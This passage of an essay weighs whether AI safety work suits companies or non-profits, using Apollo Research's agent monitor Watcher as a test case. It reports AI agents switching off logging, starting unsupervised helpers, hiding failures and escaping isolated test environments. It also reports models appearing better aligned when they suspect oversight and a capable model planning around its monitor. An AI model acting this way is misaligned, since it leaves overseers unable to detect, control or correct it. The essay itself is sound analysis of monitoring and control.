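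Hobbhahn says the answer depends almost entirely on whether the lessons from today's products apply to the far more capable systems he worries about. He expects those systems to be larger versions of current models, trained on longer tasks. If he is right, tools for running tests, monitoring agents and securing computers will need to be adapted but not replaced. Even if a future model's reasoning becomes unreadable, its interactions with other software, such as the code it writes, will probably stay readable for longer.

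For safety products to reduce severe risks, the ordinary and severe problems must overlap, as well as the systems in which they occur. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn admits that many problems don't overlap, but describes two situations in which they do. In the first, both problems need the same method. For example, an interpretability technique that explains why a model misreads medical scans might also reveal deception. In the second, the solution to the ordinary problem also blocks the severe failure, as when strict limits on who can open a file stop both a dishonest employee and a misaligned agent. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, likewise finds that many of the same tools work on both hacked and misaligned systems. But it warns that misalignment can arise in training without any attacker, and may get worse as models become more capable.

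Some of the best reasons for doubt come from Apollo itself. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) says the company made evaluations its second research priority because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now puts more effort into studying how scheming develops as training scales up. Hobbhahn's *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026) says the tools for detecting misaligned AI are degrading, partly because models increasingly think about whether someone is overseeing them and appear better aligned when they do. The software for running a test may therefore still work on the next model while the results become harder to believe.

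Hobbhahn accepts that anyone who thinks AI safety requires a theoretical breakthrough should reject his case. He excludes almost all theory from it, such as the mathematics of how goal-directed systems reason, and says that the research groups MIRI and ARC should probably not be companies. He also excludes most governance work, because he thinks building products for it is too hard.

### Agent monitoring as a test case

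Hobbhahn considers safety monitoring the most obvious product for which commercial and safety incentives align, although he wrote in January 2026 that nobody had yet verified this in practice. Apollo's own monitor, Watcher, is a good test case.

Customers buy Watcher to catch failures that would hurt them. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* promises that it will prevent data leaks, deleted code and crashes of live services. Watcher scores each of an agent's actions from 1 to 10, where 10 means a possible catastrophe for the organisation using the agent. Harm to outside clients raises the score, but the scale has no separate level for harm to millions of strangers.

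A customer's monitor also can't detect what happens inside the company developing the model, and a customer such as a bank won't pay to monitor a model it hasn't bought yet. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Hobbhahn says that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model would already do damage during training or internal tests.

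Customers also want a monitor that rarely interrupts their work. Apollo Research reports that Watcher blocks fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions in everyday use, and advertises settings that don't slow engineers down. Suppose a bank's agents take a million actions a month, and one of those actions is a subtle attempt to weaken the bank's oversight. A monitor sensitive enough to catch it might also flag 5,000 harmless actions. A developer guarding against a catastrophe could reasonably pay people to check all 5,000, but the bank would probably make the monitor less sensitive.

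Some of the work should still apply to more capable models. Watcher looks for agents that switch off logging or start unsupervised helpers, which is the kind of behaviour safety researchers fear in those models. Apollo distinguishes actions that do damage from actions that show the agent is no longer following the user's intentions. Most failures today do damage directly, but Apollo expects loss of control to become more common than direct damage as agents work for longer on their own. If that happens, businesses will start paying for work much closer to what safety researchers want.

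In Apollo Research's own tests, Watcher caught about 93 per cent of serious failures. Researchers had planted those failures in records of real coding sessions, so the result is better evidence that Watcher catches ordinary accidents than that it would catch a capable model that plans around its monitor. Apollo Research wants to secure teams of agents next and then whole companies of agents, where badly chosen incentives could teach agents to hide their failures. A record of one agent's mistakes may not help much in securing a group, since a group can go wrong while each member's actions look normal.

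A developer would have built much of this anyway. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, frontier developers already use AI monitors to review what their internal agents have done, because they worry that a misaligned model could sabotage safety work. Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents also have built-in reviewers. If a security vendor would have launched an equally good product a year after Watcher, then Watcher adds a year of protection. Mawby and Landes think even six months could matter, because so little time may be left.

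Apollo has influenced developers most clearly by testing those built-in reviewers. Apollo may have learned how to find their weaknesses by building Watcher, but a non-profit could have run the same tests without selling anything.

### Customers' wishes and donors' wishes

Kat Woods, who gives career advice to people in AI safety, thinks that for-profit companies distort their founders' priorities massively, while non-profits distort them only slightly. A donor to a safety group usually wants to improve the world, so pleasing the donor mostly means accepting the donor's judgement about how to do that, whereas a customer usually wants to improve their own life. A company may get more money and move faster, but this is worthless if it is pursuing the wrong goal. Woods advises founders to try a non-profit first and start a company only if the few funders who could afford the work have turned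 them down.

Mawby and Landes reply that research groups also have bad incentives, such as to publish at prestigious conferences, please grantmakers and build empires. They add that these groups lack the feedback a company gets from its sales.

Sales are good evidence that software works and that people want it, but poor evidence that it lowers a risk the customer doesn't bear. A bank will notice within a week if its monitor blocks too many harmless actions, but it may never notice if the monitor misses sabotage.

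How much this matters depends on the transfer assumption and on the company's size. A non-profit might have ten staff, seven of whom work directly on severe risks, while a company has 50 staff who build a monitor. If an hour of product work does a fifth as much to reduce severe risks as an hour of direct research, the company does as much as ten direct researchers, which is more than the non-profit's seven. If it does a twentieth as much, the company does only as much as two and a half. The two organisations are equal at 14 per cent. Nobody has measured the real figure, so sensible people can disagree about whether the same company helps.

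### Making AI more profitable

Another objection is that safety products remove a limit on the use of AI. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of a robot that cleans houses but occasionally kills babies. Nobody could sell it profitably, so fixing the fault also makes it possible to sell. This is plainly good in the case of the robot, but extra sales of AI help pay for more capable models, whose faults may be much harder to fix.

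Apollo's sales pitch supports the first half of this argument. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) describes agents as "too insecure and unreliable to run unsupervised at scale", which forces companies to choose between productivity and safety. Apollo built Watcher to remove that choice, so its customers will presumably run more agents.

A reader who was considering building monitors worried, in a comment on *The case for AGI safety products*, that a "safety monitor" might in practice just make AI more reliable for business. The reader suggested asking whether a developer that cared only about money would have built the same thing. Someone at Apollo conceded in reply that good monitors would probably make commercial AI more effective, but argued that faster programmers outside the frontier developers do very little harm, and that a monitor adds almost nothing to the work of the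 hundreds of people who push the frontier full-time. The reader answered that more commercial use still makes new models more profitable to develop and a collapse in investment less likely.

A rough estimate suggests that at least one safety company, Apollo Research, adds little to AI developers' revenue, which counts in its favour. Apollo says that its monitoring product, Watcher, monitors trillions of tokens a month. If that means 5 trillion, and customers pay developers an average of $1 per million tokens, the monitored agents bring in $60 million a year. Even if none of those agents would have run without Watcher, that is less than 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue.

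The whole industry could have a much larger effect. If fear of accidents makes businesses spend a tenth less on AI than they otherwise would, and monitors remove that fear, developers' revenue from those businesses rises by about 11 per cent. The benefits of better monitoring also grow with the industry, and they have to be weighed against the extra speed. In Gan's model, faster racing cancels only part of the benefit of better safety research, but that research directly reduces the risk of a catastrophe. A product that only prevents deleted files and wrong prices has no such benefit to offset the acceleration, so the objection is strong against those products and fairly weak against ones that catch deception.

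### Visible failures as a brake

Some critics go further and see visible accidents as a useful brake, because they keep up the pressure on companies and governments.

The response to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how strong this restraint is. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that in late September a legal group sued OpenAI, asking a California court to bar its agents from accessing other people's computers without permission. OpenAI said the suit had no merit. The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents, which Sam Altman declined to attend. The chairman, Josh Hawley, argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause.

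Krishnan (2026) writes in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several senators wanted more public reporting of incidents, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. OhmyNews' *AI 인류 장악 확률 33%"... 이조차 낙관적이라는 연구원의 증언* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new products about ten days after their chief executives had called for a slower pace. Even a failure of this size had little visible effect on releases, though it led to lawsuits and political attention that may later produce laws.

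Most safety products would barely have reduced the pressure that accidents create to slow AI development. The breach began in OpenAI's own tests, where no customer's monitor was running. OhmyNews counts 13 escapes from isolated environments that developers had disclosed by the end of September: five at OpenAI, four at Anthropic, three at Google and one at Meta. Stopping a shop's agent from deleting its stock records wouldn't have hidden any of them. The objection that safety products reduce this pressure applies better to tools that developers use internally, but those are also the tools that could prevent the worst accidents.

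### Secrecy and staff

A non-profit can publish everything it learns, while a company has a reason to keep its best methods from competitors. Mawby and Landes reply that without the company, nobody would have done the research, and hidden research is better than none. They also point to Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt and, by one estimate, saved a million lives. But Volvo made its money from cars, whereas a start-up that gives away its only product has nothing left to sell.

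Safety companies publish a good deal. Apollo Research has described in detail the failures Watcher looks for and how it scores them, and says it publishes its findings to help AGI developers improve their own monitors. But a long list of papers is only weak evidence of openness, since a company can also withhold methods, as Goodfire does.

Customers' records are a harder problem than trade secrets. Hobbhahn argues that companies get real-world data that researchers could not otherwise obtain, and examples of models misbehaving in real work would help the whole field. But a record of a coding agent's failure often contains the customer's private code. Because Apollo Research lets customers keep such records on their own computers, it may never see the failures it wanted to learn from. The tests it published for Watcher used its own coding sessions and an outside dataset, SWE-chat, so they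 don't yet show that customers' data has improved the research.

The reply about secrecy assumes that companies bring new people into the field. If they mainly hire researchers from non-profits, work that used to be public becomes private. There are known examples of both. Apollo's conversion put an existing non-profit team inside a company, whereas Goodfire's Eric Ho had worked in recruiting and its researcher Nick Cammarata once worked at OpenAI. Supporters of safety companies add that many engineers who want to help are better at building products than at independent research, and might otherwise work on making models more capable. There is no public count of where safety companies' staff came from or what they would have done instead. Company shares will attract some people whom a non-profit could never afford, but also researchers who would otherwise have stayed at non-profits.

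### Which work suits a company

Companies are the best place to do safety work that harms its buyers when done badly. The case for selling other kinds of safety work is much weaker.

| Work | Likely payer | Form the arguments favour |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and securing agents that businesses use | Those businesses | Company |
| Software for testing and examining models | Developers and businesses | Company or non-profit |
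| Public judgements about a developer's safety | Donors, or developers under a legal duty | Non-profit or independent auditor |
| Useful research with only a few buyers | Some developers, plus donors | Non-profit or small consultancy |
| Theory | Donors and governments | Non-profit or university |
| Most governance work | Donors and governments | Non-profit, or a team without profit targets |

Both companies and organisations outside the for-profit sector can build testing software that people want to use. Hobbhahn praises two tools from outside the for-profit sector, Inspect and Docent, although he thinks companies could have built them. A company makes more sense when the tool needs a sales team, constant support or a lot of computing power.

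One organisation can also do several kinds of work. Apollo sells Watcher, studies scheming and has a governance team that planned to open a Washington office in June 2026. That team fits Hobbhahn's exception for governance teams that sit inside a larger organisation and don't have to make money. Such teams still depend on continued funding, and in a bad year a company may first cut the team that has no customers.

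Founders can do a lot of damage by choosing between a for-profit and a non-profit before they know who will pay for their work. A commenter on *There should be more alignment driven startups* had seen several companies fail because the founders' personal goals, a business plan they meant to work out later and their duties to investors conflicted. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn suggests funding founders for six months while they find out whether their research could become a product. If it could, the money would convert into shares in a public benefit corporation. If not, it would become a donation to a non-profit. He names a few programmes that come close to this, including Seldon Lab, though Seldon requires founders to be for-profit, so they have to decide before they start.
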